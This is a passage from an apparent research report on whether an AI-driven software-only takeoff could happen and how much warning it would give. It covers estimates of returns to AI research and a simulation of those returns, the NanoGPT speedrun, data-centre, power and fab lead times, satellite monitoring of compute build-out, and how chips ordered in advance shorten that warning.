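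Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards, because the estimates leave out improvements to finished models, such as better prompting and tools, and largely leave out new abilities. They think each omission could plausibly double r, and their best guess is 1 to 4. The adjustments are judgements, so the upper half of that range is based on much less data than the estimates in the table.

Measuring research effort is the weakest part of the method. For image recognition, the survey counted the researchers who wrote relevant papers. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers on natural language processing. But ideas cross between fields, so a count of language papers misses some relevant work. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses connections between layers that researchers first developed for image recognition.

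Choosing whose effort to count can move r across the threshold. Tadepalli reports that staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector grow about 23% a year. If efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.07 with the companies' growth rate and about 4.4 with the sector's. If progress at the leading companies depends heavily on outside research, the right value of r lies between the two.

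Efficiency is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms, and AI researchers on a fixed set of chips may not be able to improve data at the same rate. Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier studies underestimated the rate of software progress. Correcting that would raise r.

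All of these estimates come from years in which compute was growing. Ho and Whitfill show how this could matter in a second calculation, which treats research at OpenAI since 2022 as a mixture of staff and compute. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, and compute accounted for roughly two thirds of research costs. Combined with software efficiency growth of about threefold a year, these figures give an r of about 0.96.

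If compute stops growing, the AI workforce can raise only the labour part of research effort. At an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, labour accounts for a third of the effect, so r has to exceed 3 for software to keep accelerating alone. Equivalently, a third of r has to exceed 1, and for language models it is only about 0.6, since r is estimated at 1.9. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to exceed 1 in the long run, but if it is well below 1, even a high r can't sustain the acceleration for long. We therefore need estimates of both r and the elasticity to tell whether takeoff would be software-only or compute-bound.

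Even with r below 1, progress would not be slow at first. In an example from Eth and Davidson, full automation of AI research shortens the first doubling of software to one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly similar to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Outsiders who saw only the first month would have trouble telling these cases apart.

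### What Tadepalli simulated

Tadepalli (October 2026) puts data into the model in which a software-only takeoff requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. The return to efficiency is easier to calculate than the return to capability, because it is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, which comes to 1.07.

Estimating the return to capability requires a measure of how much research AI can do. Since nobody has a complete list of research tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the times people took on 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates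 about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute, and gets a return of 3.45.

There is little evidence on long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months. Fitting the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour implies that each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Even then, with the other inputs unchanged, the return is about 1.4.

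Tadepalli gave each of six inputs to the simulation a range that covers the published estimates: the growth of efficiency, research staff and time horizons, the share of time-horizon growth due to software, the distribution of task lengths, and how easily one research task can replace another. The simulation then drew a random value for each input and calculated both returns, 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the return for capability exceeded 1 in 37%, only the return for efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

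The 49% is the share of input combinations that pass the test when the inputs come from ranges Tadepalli chose, and different ranges would give a different share. As he says, it is not the probability of a software-only takeoff. Passing the test means that progress would eventually keep accelerating, but it doesn't give a date, a speed or a length of warning.

The model leaves out experiment compute, so many of the draws that pass would stall anyway if the frontier-experiment version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate is right. But the model may understate the case for a takeoff, because it treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient. The data also cover different periods, with staff figures starting in late 2022 and the main efficiency figure covering April 2024 to November 2025.

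The pace of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty behind the 49%. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw passes, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress pass, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of that pace. The one given half the weight tracks the price of running freely available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. It implies a 3.2-fold gain a year. Two others, for training language models and image recognition systems, imply yearly gains of about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold. The fourth is far lower, at roughly 9% a year. It comes from researchers who retrained older model designs and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between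 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, while changes that help equally at every size multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6 over the whole period.

If Tadepalli dropped this low figure and kept the relative weights of the others, the return to efficiency would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26. If he relied on it alone, the return would be about 0.1, and a software-only takeoff would be impossible in his model. The low figure is right only if researchers with fixed compute can't find the improvements that matter most at large scale. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on nearly the same question, which past data haven't resolved.

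### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because the hardware stays the same, every record is a software improvement. METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set on the main track, for a model with 124 million parameters, between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

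Most of the gain came from ideas that already existed, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that software can improve quickly on fixed chips. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or code libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas invented within the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6. Other people had already run many of the experiments behind the imported ideas, often with far more compute. The speedrun was furthest behind published research at the start, when only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

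That one early invention, a method for adjusting a model during training called Muon, is the speedrun's best evidence for the software-only route. Developers later used Muon to train large models including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so researchers can find at least some valuable ideas in small experiments.

Four records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, are credited to an AI system alongside a person. The systems were purpose-built for research, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. One of them noticed that the training code had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR doesn't conclude that AI produces shallower ideas than people, because recent human records look much the same and four cases are too few. We also don't know how much direction people gave the systems, how many attempts failed, or how much compute the attempts used. Without the compute figure,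 we can't tell whether AI labour replaced compute or used a great deal of it.

The speedrun's rules limit the compute used in a record run but not the compute used to develop it. At the current record time, a single machine with eight chips could run about a thousand full-size experiments in a day. A leading AI company needs about three months for one full-size training run. The speedrun therefore hardly faces the shortage of near-frontier experiments that might limit a takeoff.

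For this reason, failure at small scale would be more informative than success. If thousands of capable AI researchers couldn't speed up progress much where full-size experiments need little compute, they would be unlikely to do so where those experiments are scarce. Success would leave open whether they could also speed up frontier training. METR also warns that a model may have been trained on text describing the winning ideas, and that training on text is only one part of developing an AI system. A July note by METR (2026) adds that reports of AI contributions to such contests favour successes, so they are hard to generalise from.

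### A trial that could measure the elasticity

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides how to allocate resources. Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much software progress they make. They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data. METR suggests starting AI agents from a chosen point in the speedrun's history, giving them far more compute than anyone has publicly tried, and comparing their progress with human progress from the same point.

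METR has run a randomised trial of AI assistance, though it didn't vary the compute available for experiments. As Tadepalli describes it, 16 experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. In a larger follow-up with 57 developers, METR says participants were selective about which tasks they submitted and reported their time unreliably. Researchers running a trial of research labour would have to assign the tasks themselves and measure the results directly.

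To measure the elasticity, the trial would also have to vary labour and compute separately. Some teams would get more research labour, some more compute, some both, and some neither. The teams that get both are necessary because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and without those teams, this duplication could look like a shortage of compute.

The trial would need a large increase in labour. With only ten times the labour, the growth formula gives nearly the same pace at elasticities of 0.83 and 1, and a noisy trial could easily miss the difference. With a hundred times the labour, it gives speed-ups of 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 6-fold at 0.83, 10-fold at 1 and about 35-fold at 2.58. Hiring a hundred times as many people for each team would be impractical, but running a hundred times as many AI agents might be feasible. The compute for running the agents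 would have to be counted separately from the compute for their experiments, because otherwise the trial could count extra compute as extra labour.

This design could distinguish between the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's estimate only if the trial also varied the size of the model that the teams had to improve. If progress depends on raw compute, a larger target model shouldn't slow the teams down. If it depends on near-frontier experiments, a target that takes ten times as much compute to train should slow them as much as a tenfold cut in their compute budget. The organisers would then test each team's best ideas in a training run much larger than the teams' budgets allowed, to find out which ideas still work.

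A trial lasting a few weeks could still underestimate the elasticity, which tends to be higher over longer periods. Its results would also apply only to the AI agents available at the time, and better agents might design more informative experiments. The largest practical obstacle is the last step, testing ideas at frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill note that this takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

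## Construction and supply records: how long new compute takes

If scarce compute limits software progress, a company that reaches the limit has to add chips before it can accelerate again. How long that takes depends mostly on whether the chips, buildings and power already exist. A company can rent a few hundred idle chips within days, but it would wait four or five years for chips from a factory that nobody has started to build.

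### The stages and how long each takes

A data centre depends on two supply chains. In the first, engineers design a chip, a factory called a fab produces it on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant joins the finished pieces to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The second provides the building, cooling and electricity.

A company that orders an existing chip model skips much of the chip production process, because the design is finished and a fab is already producing it, but the order still takes tens of weeks. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips to a research cluster, according to Epoch AI's 2025 compilation of lead times. The six months covers the whole wait and isn't broken down into wafers, packaging and memory. A new chip design adds many months while fabs learn to make it.

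Most of the durations in the table come from Epoch AI. The range for data centres comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes Epoch AI's database of large sites. The figures for renewable projects and transmission lines are rougher and come from neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a copy of a 2025 article.

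| Stage | Duration | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of an existing chip model | About half a year | A place in the supplier's queue |
| More capacity in an existing fab | About 2 years | New machines, which take 12–18 months to arrive |
| New fab | 2.5–3 years to build, 4–5 years in total | Permits and site preparation, then machines |
| Data centre, from start of construction to operation | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | A site and permits |
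| Fitting out a finished data-centre building | About 150 days | The roof, then cooling and power |
| Large power plant | 2–6 years in the past | Approval and turbines |
| Solar, wind or battery project | About 5 years | Permits and a study of its effect on the grid |
| Transmission line | About 10 years | Land and permits |

Some of these figures are estimates. For example, the 150 days is a default that Epoch AI uses when it has no better evidence about a site. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI moves the date back.

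Estimates of build time also depend on when the count starts. Epoch AI starts counting when workers begin to clear the land. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months for most data centres, counted from the concept until the site is ready to run.

Adding up the rows would overstate the wait because many stages overlap. Suppose a company needs 18 months to put up a building, six months to get chips and three years to connect to the grid. Done one after another, these steps would take five years. But the company can apply for the connection and start building on the same day, then order the chips a year later, so the hardware is in use after three years. Faster chip delivery wouldn't shorten the wait. If the company runs the site on its own gas turbines until the grid connection is ready, it can start after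 18 months.

Other stages can't overlap. Workers can't install server racks before the building has a roof, the chips can't run without cooling and power, and a new fab can't produce anything until its machines arrive. A stage adds warning time only if everything else has to wait for it, and the bottleneck can change when a company finds a way around the slowest stage.

### Epoch AI's ladder of lead times

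Epoch AI arranged lead times by the size of the investment. Small investments can use existing hardware, while progressively larger ones need new buildings, then new power plants and finally new fabs.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
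| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Substantially upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

From these figures, Epoch AI concludes that the lead time grows by roughly one year for every tenfold increase in compute. In the table, a chip order of about $170 million, the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, takes half a year, and a $300 billion investment takes about four and a half. That is four more years over slightly more than three tenfold increases in spending, or about 1.2 years for each.

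At the end of the same article, Epoch AI says that lead times might plausibly grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months". This wording implies that eight months was its main estimate, and Epoch AI doesn't reconcile it with the one-year figure. All three numbers are additions to the existing lead time. If $10 billion of compute takes two years to arrive, $100 billion would take three years by the one-year figure, and two years and four months by the lowest.

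Epoch AI's definition of lead time is also slightly broader than the time from deciding to add hardware to using it. The definition covers the time from planning a new AI model to releasing it, and Epoch AI admits that the exact start and end are vague.

Longer lead times slow investment because investors rarely commit everything at once. They pay for perhaps ten times more compute, wait to see whether it earns money, then decide on the next round. The longer the hardware takes, the later they decide. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035. A one-year delay for each tenfold increase would explain less than two of those five extra years. The rest comes from Epoch AI's assumption that delays accumulate as compute grows.

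The ladder's construction times for data centres already look too long. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a one-gigawatt site, which draws about as much power as Seattle, at around $30 billion. The ladder gives two to three years for a project of that size, although the article's text allows for one year because large sites open building by building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, whose findings run to November 2026, reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

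The biggest sites don't show the predicted slowdown either. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This doesn't refute the forecast for OpenAI, which concerns the company's total compute. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* claims that large campuses no longer take longer than midsize ones, and that the median time to get online fell by five months in 2025. SynMax sells this kind of data, so its claim deserves some caution, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's own later findings.

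None of this evidence shows how quickly anyone could build new chip fabs, because fast data centre construction uses chips from existing ones.

### What Colossus had before construction began

The best-known example of fast construction is Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says it was told to expect 24 months and finished in 122 days. It then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. The company's timeline shows 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to the full 200,000 chips in February 2025, about two months longer than the two building times combined.

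xAI started with a large building. As Lockwood records, the cluster stands in a former appliance factory that xAI leases, so nobody had to clear land or wait for a roof. He also reports Nvidia's figure of 19 days between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. Installing the chips was therefore a small part of the job.

Nvidia had no spare production at the time, and heise online's *xAI has apparently completed the world's fastest supercomputer* reported that it was unclear where xAI had found 100,000 H100s at short notice. Somebody had presumably ordered many of them earlier or given up a place in the queue. In either case, the 122-day build time does not include the time it took to make the chips.

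Grid power took much longer than the computers. In July 2024, the local utility listed an 8-megawatt substation at the site and a future 150-megawatt one, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The cluster needed far more than 8 megawatts, so xAI brought in temporary gas turbines. The new substation began supplying 150 megawatts on 1 May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). That was almost a year after groundbreaking, about three times as long as xAI took to build the cluster.

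The turbines also depended on lenient enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 and that aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

xAI followed a similar plan for Colossus 2, the much larger successor. It bought a former Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators allowed it to run turbines for twelve months while it built a permanent plant. The Tom's Hardware article *xAI's new gas turbine facility* counted 460 megawatts of turbines at the two Colossus sites, including some still under construction, and reported that xAI had assembled them in less than a year.

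Sources disagree on how long xAI took to build Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 12 months. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* says that xAI did in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at their site in Abilene, Texas. The two sources probably use different milestones, which is a general problem with such comparisons. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when the first cluster works.

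Colossus therefore shows how fast a determined company can combine a building, chips and turbines that already exist. In a takeoff, an AI company that had prepared in this way could add a great deal of compute in four months. But the fast cases don't show how long it takes to produce more buildings, chips and turbines once companies have used up the existing supply.

### Hyperion and Arizona

Meta announced its Hyperion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024 as a $10 billion project. It has since grown to more than $50 billion and five gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants Draws Scrutiny*. Epoch AI expected the site to have more than 1.5 gigawatts by late 2029 or 2030 and estimated a lead time of four to five years.

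Unlike Colossus, Hyperion needs more permanent power than the local grid can supply. Biz New Orleans' *Judge Rejects Meta Challenge in Hyperion Case* describes a plan for ten gas plants, totalling about 7.5 gigawatts, and about 240 miles of new high-voltage lines. State regulators approved three of the plants in August 2025. According to ynet's *מטא הגיעה לעיירה שכוחת אל כדי להפוך אותה לאימפריה*, the utility, Entergy Louisiana, expects to have gas power for the site by the end of 2028. The data centre should be running by 2030.

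Entergy is asking for approval of the other seven plants in December 2026, two years after Meta announced the project. If they take as long as the first plants, they will start up around spring 2030. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the cost of one of the approved plants has risen by 63% and that Entergy had acquired only 41 of the 320 tracts it needs for rights of way. Either problem could cause delays that Meta and its chip suppliers can do little about.

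At Abilene, OpenAI's partners run the site on gas turbines first and connect it to the grid later. The developer, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts about two years after construction began. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the project required several thousand construction workers and a plot larger than 450 football pitches.

Companies have fewer ways to speed up fab construction. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's leading chips, planned to build its Arizona plant in about three years. American fabs took about two and a half years to build on average between 2010 and 2020. Epoch AI estimates a total of four to five years, including permits and preparation. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects the current government to complete them faster.

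Many of a new fab's early chips have defects, and the share that work rises over months. Upgrading an existing fab avoids construction but not this learning period, and the owner still has to wait 12 to 18 months for machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML.

The time it takes to build a fab would delay a company on the verge of a takeoff only at very large scale. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made one to two million H100 chips in 2024, while an investment of $300 billion might require tens or hundreds of millions. The company couldn't divert that many from other customers, because they wouldn't exist. Below that scale, it can buy or rent chips that existing fabs are already producing, and other customers have to wait for new fabs.

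### What holds up new compute in late 2026

By late 2026, access to power is a serious obstacle in the United States. According to the 2025 article on neonvagabond.xyz, the backlog for gas turbines extended into the early 2030s. Buyers could still find smaller units, as xAI did, but a company that wants a large new plant may have to wait for a turbine to finish construction.

Texas is a clear recent example of a delay that engineering cannot remove. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's electricity regulators and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit all data centres seeking to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more on the same day. It also paused Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new users.

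On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. This affected companies that hoped to avoid the grid, because on-site gas turbines need air pollution permits. For about eight weeks, both the grid and on-site power were officially closed to new projects. The agency resumed its reviews by 16 November, but according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, nobody had found a public notice lifting the grid pause as of 28 November. By then the pause had lasted 117 days, nearly as long as xAI took to build Colossus.

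ERCOT's audit findings are due on 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93% of the 465 projects in the survey had answered by early November. The delay may continue under Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election and takes office in January. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, she promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until the legislature passes stricter rules.

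Even without a pause, many projects in the queue for the Texas grid will never be built, so estimating upcoming compute from the size of the queue would overstate it several times over. In August the queue held more than 1,800 requests for over 474 gigawatts, while the state's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and another 158 projects with 127.9 gigawatts in a lower one, and it left 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts out of the study.

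Texas is also considering a standard contract under which a data centre would pay in full for the equipment that connects it to the grid, and ERCOT could in some circumstances reassign capacity a customer had reserved. This might remove speculative projects and shorten the queue for the others.

The obstacles to building data centres vary by site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a review of OpenAI's large American projects, lists financing, equipment and local opposition, including a ban on further data centres in Lordstown, Ohio. Plans can also shrink after construction has begun, as when OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

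### What outsiders can see, and how early

Gigawatt-scale data centres are hard to hide. Their chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outside the buildings or on the roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Researchers also look for rows of backup generators and the substation that brings in power.

Epoch AI combines these images with permits and company statements. Building permits can reveal a project before construction begins, and air permits often list the number and size of the generators, which researchers can use to estimate the site's power use. Free satellite images, taken roughly every three days, show when the land is cleared and when the roofs go on. Land clearing comes one to 3.6 years before operation (see table), so an observer could know about a typical large site at least a year before it starts working. An observer who first notices the site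 when its roof is finished would have only about five months' notice.

The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates shows how useful images of construction sites can be. The Federation of American Scientists found construction yards in an image from May 2024, five months before the builder, Khazna, officially announced the project. Khazna promised to have it operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations. The same announcement moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026. That is 26 months after the official start, within the usual range of 18 to 30.

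Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's working AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. The database can miss small sites, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI once estimated the capacity of a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, realised this was implausible for the building's size, and found that it had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. But its estimates are usually much closer. Where it could check them against other figures, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

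The database covers only the next two to three years, since it includes planned sites only after construction has started. Permits for fabs and orders for their machines could in principle extend that range, because ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine and the extra chips come later. An observer who learned of a large order could expect more chips in about two years.

The shortcuts that speed up a project also give outsiders less notice of it. A company that moves into an existing factory doesn't clear any land, and one that buys an old power plant doesn't need to build a new one. In Memphis, the most revealing outside evidence was the row of turbines, which environmental groups photographed when many were already running.

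Regulators can sometimes obtain information that satellite images don't show. In Louisiana, an administrative judge ordered Meta to hand over the evidence behind its forecasts of investment, jobs and power use for the Hyperion data center, and found that the utility, Entergy, didn't have the data behind the power forecast. Meta is contesting the order. Without such information, outsiders can estimate how much compute a site will hold but often can't tell who will use it.

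### Could money, politics or AI shorten the wait?

Rich companies have paid to add compute faster. Meta took two to three years to build each of its first five buildings in New Albany, Ohio. For the next five, it put up large tents. All five were standing within a few months, and Meta expected to complete them within a year. xAI bought a power plant and rented turbines.

But this works better for one company than for all of them together. When Nvidia is fully booked, a company that pays extra for chips gets them ahead of another buyer, but the total number of chips stays the same. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the economics of the boom, argues that suppliers are slow to expand because makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear would have to build new factories, which pay for themselves only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. AI companies could share that risk by guaranteeing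 purchases for decades, but they would have to believe that the demand will last.

Warning time depends partly on whether one company or the whole industry has reached its compute limit. If a takeoff starts inside one company, that company may need only enough hardware to raise its own limit, and it can buy that hardware quickly by outbidding others. If the whole industry has reached its limit, someone has to produce more chips and power, which takes years.

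Political support could remove some of the delay. Epoch AI suggests that companies could start on permits before they have the funding, and that a government could spend heavily in advance, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. Mississippi's temporary permission for xAI's turbines is a small-scale example of such support, and Louisiana fast-tracked Entergy's seven gas plants, which annoyed consumer groups. But Texas welcomed data centres until residents of both parties turned against them, and the governor then halted them within a few months. Politics can therefore lengthen lead times too, and companies can't count on political support lasting through a four-year project.

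AI might also help with construction by designing better sites or running robots that build them, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. How far advanced AI could speed up chip-making depends on what happens after software gains run out. AI that speeds up research would help with construction only after a delay, because machines that could pour concrete or assemble turbines faster would first have to be built in large numbers.

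Epoch AI doubts that companies can shorten lead times enough to avoid a slowdown, though it concedes that there is little evidence on how much time they can save by spending more. The fast cases since then have weakened its argument for data centres but barely affected it for fabs and transmission lines. They also relied on shortcuts in limited supply, such as empty factories and retired power plants. Each can speed up only one project, so the next company has to find another or build its own.

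## Investment records: how chips bought in advance shorten the warning

Hardware lead times provide warning only if companies order the hardware after a sign of runaway progress appears. In 2026, companies are ordering compute so far ahead that much of the construction could happen before any such sign.

### What is left of a lead time

The remaining slack is the lead time minus the age of the order when the sign appears. If a company ordered a two-year project 18 months before the sign, six months of slack remain.

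Because the stages of a project overlap, a site's slack is the longest of the remaining waits. Suppose that when the sign appears, a company is four months into a six-month wait for chips, 18 months into a two-year building project and 20 months into a three-year wait for a grid connection. The chips are two months away, the building six and the grid connection 16, so the slack is 16 months. If gas turbines can replace the grid connection, the slack is six months.

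Chips bought in advance shorten the warning no matter who ordered them or why. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic rents all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had broken ground on Colossus 1 in 2024, so Anthropic only had to wait for the two companies to agree.

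Some compute is only weeks or months from use because its owners have the chips but haven't installed them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Installation is also getting faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

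### What companies have already ordered

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent more than $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. In January, the expected total was a little over $640 billion.

These totals are a rough measure of AI compute. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. Fitzgerald counts Microsoft's $170 billion towards 2026, while United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, assigns it to the fiscal year ending in June 2027.

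The German investor article *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) also includes Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The total for all eight companies is about $973 billion, although Oracle's figure runs to May 2027 and SpaceX also spends money on rockets.

Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Nvidia forecast on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the five largest cloud companies will have $1.3 trillion in capital spending in 2027, up from nearly $800 billion in 2026. Nvidia sells them chips, so it has an interest in a high forecast. But Bank of America's estimate is not much lower, at $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

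Purchase commitments are more informative about slack than capital spending, which measures what companies are paying for now. Commitments cover goods that suppliers haven't delivered yet, and some companies report when the payments fall due. The table compares Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers on two dates, in billions of dollars. The July figures come from Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) and the October ones from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

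| When Nvidia expects to take delivery | Committed by 26 July 2026 | Committed by 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to late January 2027 | 92 | 69 |
| February 2027 to January 2028 | 87 | 203 |
| February 2028 to January 2029 | 88 | 92 |
| Later | 12 | 26 |
| Total | 279 | 390 |

In three months, Nvidia more than doubled its supply commitments for the year starting in February 2027. At the end of October, 18% of the supplies it had ordered were due within three months and 70% within fifteen, so these orders would already have been in place if a warning sign had appeared then. The orders are mostly for parts and manufacturing capacity, so the finished chips reach customers somewhat later. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said the latest increase came mainly from multiyear contracts for memory, one of the parts that can delay chip production.

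Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ordered even further ahead. 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts its purchase commitments at $811 billion at the end of June, up almost $500 billion in three months. Only about $201 billion of that was due within a year. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), citing Alphabet's quarterly filing, puts the total at $924 billion by the end of September. The commitments cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, and Alphabet does not publish the split.

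Part of this capacity is still under construction. Rijo lists $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will begin paying for two data centres it partly owns, one in Texas in 2028 and one in Louisiana in 2029. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

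Alphabet's purchase commitments exceed the $568 billion in future revenue that its customers have signed contracts for by $357 billion. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet also uses compute for its own products, and some of its purchases are unrelated to cloud customers. Even so, the company is clearly buying for demand that it expects but that nobody has yet contracted for.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. It expects the stock to grow two- to threefold in 2026, because spending is rising by about 70% and chips deliver roughly 30% more compute per dollar each year. Nvidia's sales support this forecast. It reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, up 110% on the year before. If spending on all AI chips grew at the same rate over the whole year, the stock would grow about 2.4-fold, or 2.8-fold with the usual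 gain in compute per dollar.

### When existing compute is enough

Suppose that a runaway software loop needs ten times as much compute as the world has today, if it runs on today's software. Both a larger stock and more efficient software bring that target closer. If the stock grows by a factor g each year and software efficiency by a factor s, the gap closes after

t = ln 10 / ln(g × s)

years. With the stock growing 2.2-fold and efficiency threefold, the product is 6.6 and the gap closes in about 15 months. From then on, nobody needs to order any more hardware to reach the target, so hardware lead times provide no more warning.

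| Growth of the compute stock per year | Efficiency grows 1.09-fold a year | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 years | 25 months | 15 months |
| 2.2-fold | 32 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 3-fold | 23 months | 13 months | 10 months |

The tenfold target is only an example, because nobody knows how much compute a software-only takeoff needs. In the formula, each further factor of ten adds the same amount of time, so a hundredfold target would take 29 months instead of 15 at the middle rates.

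The growth rate of 2.2 comes from Epoch AI and describes OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to around $13 billion in mid-2025. It is a limited basis because it covers only one company and one year, and doesn't account for a dollar buying more computing power each year. Using OpenAI's power capacity instead, Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew about fourfold a year.

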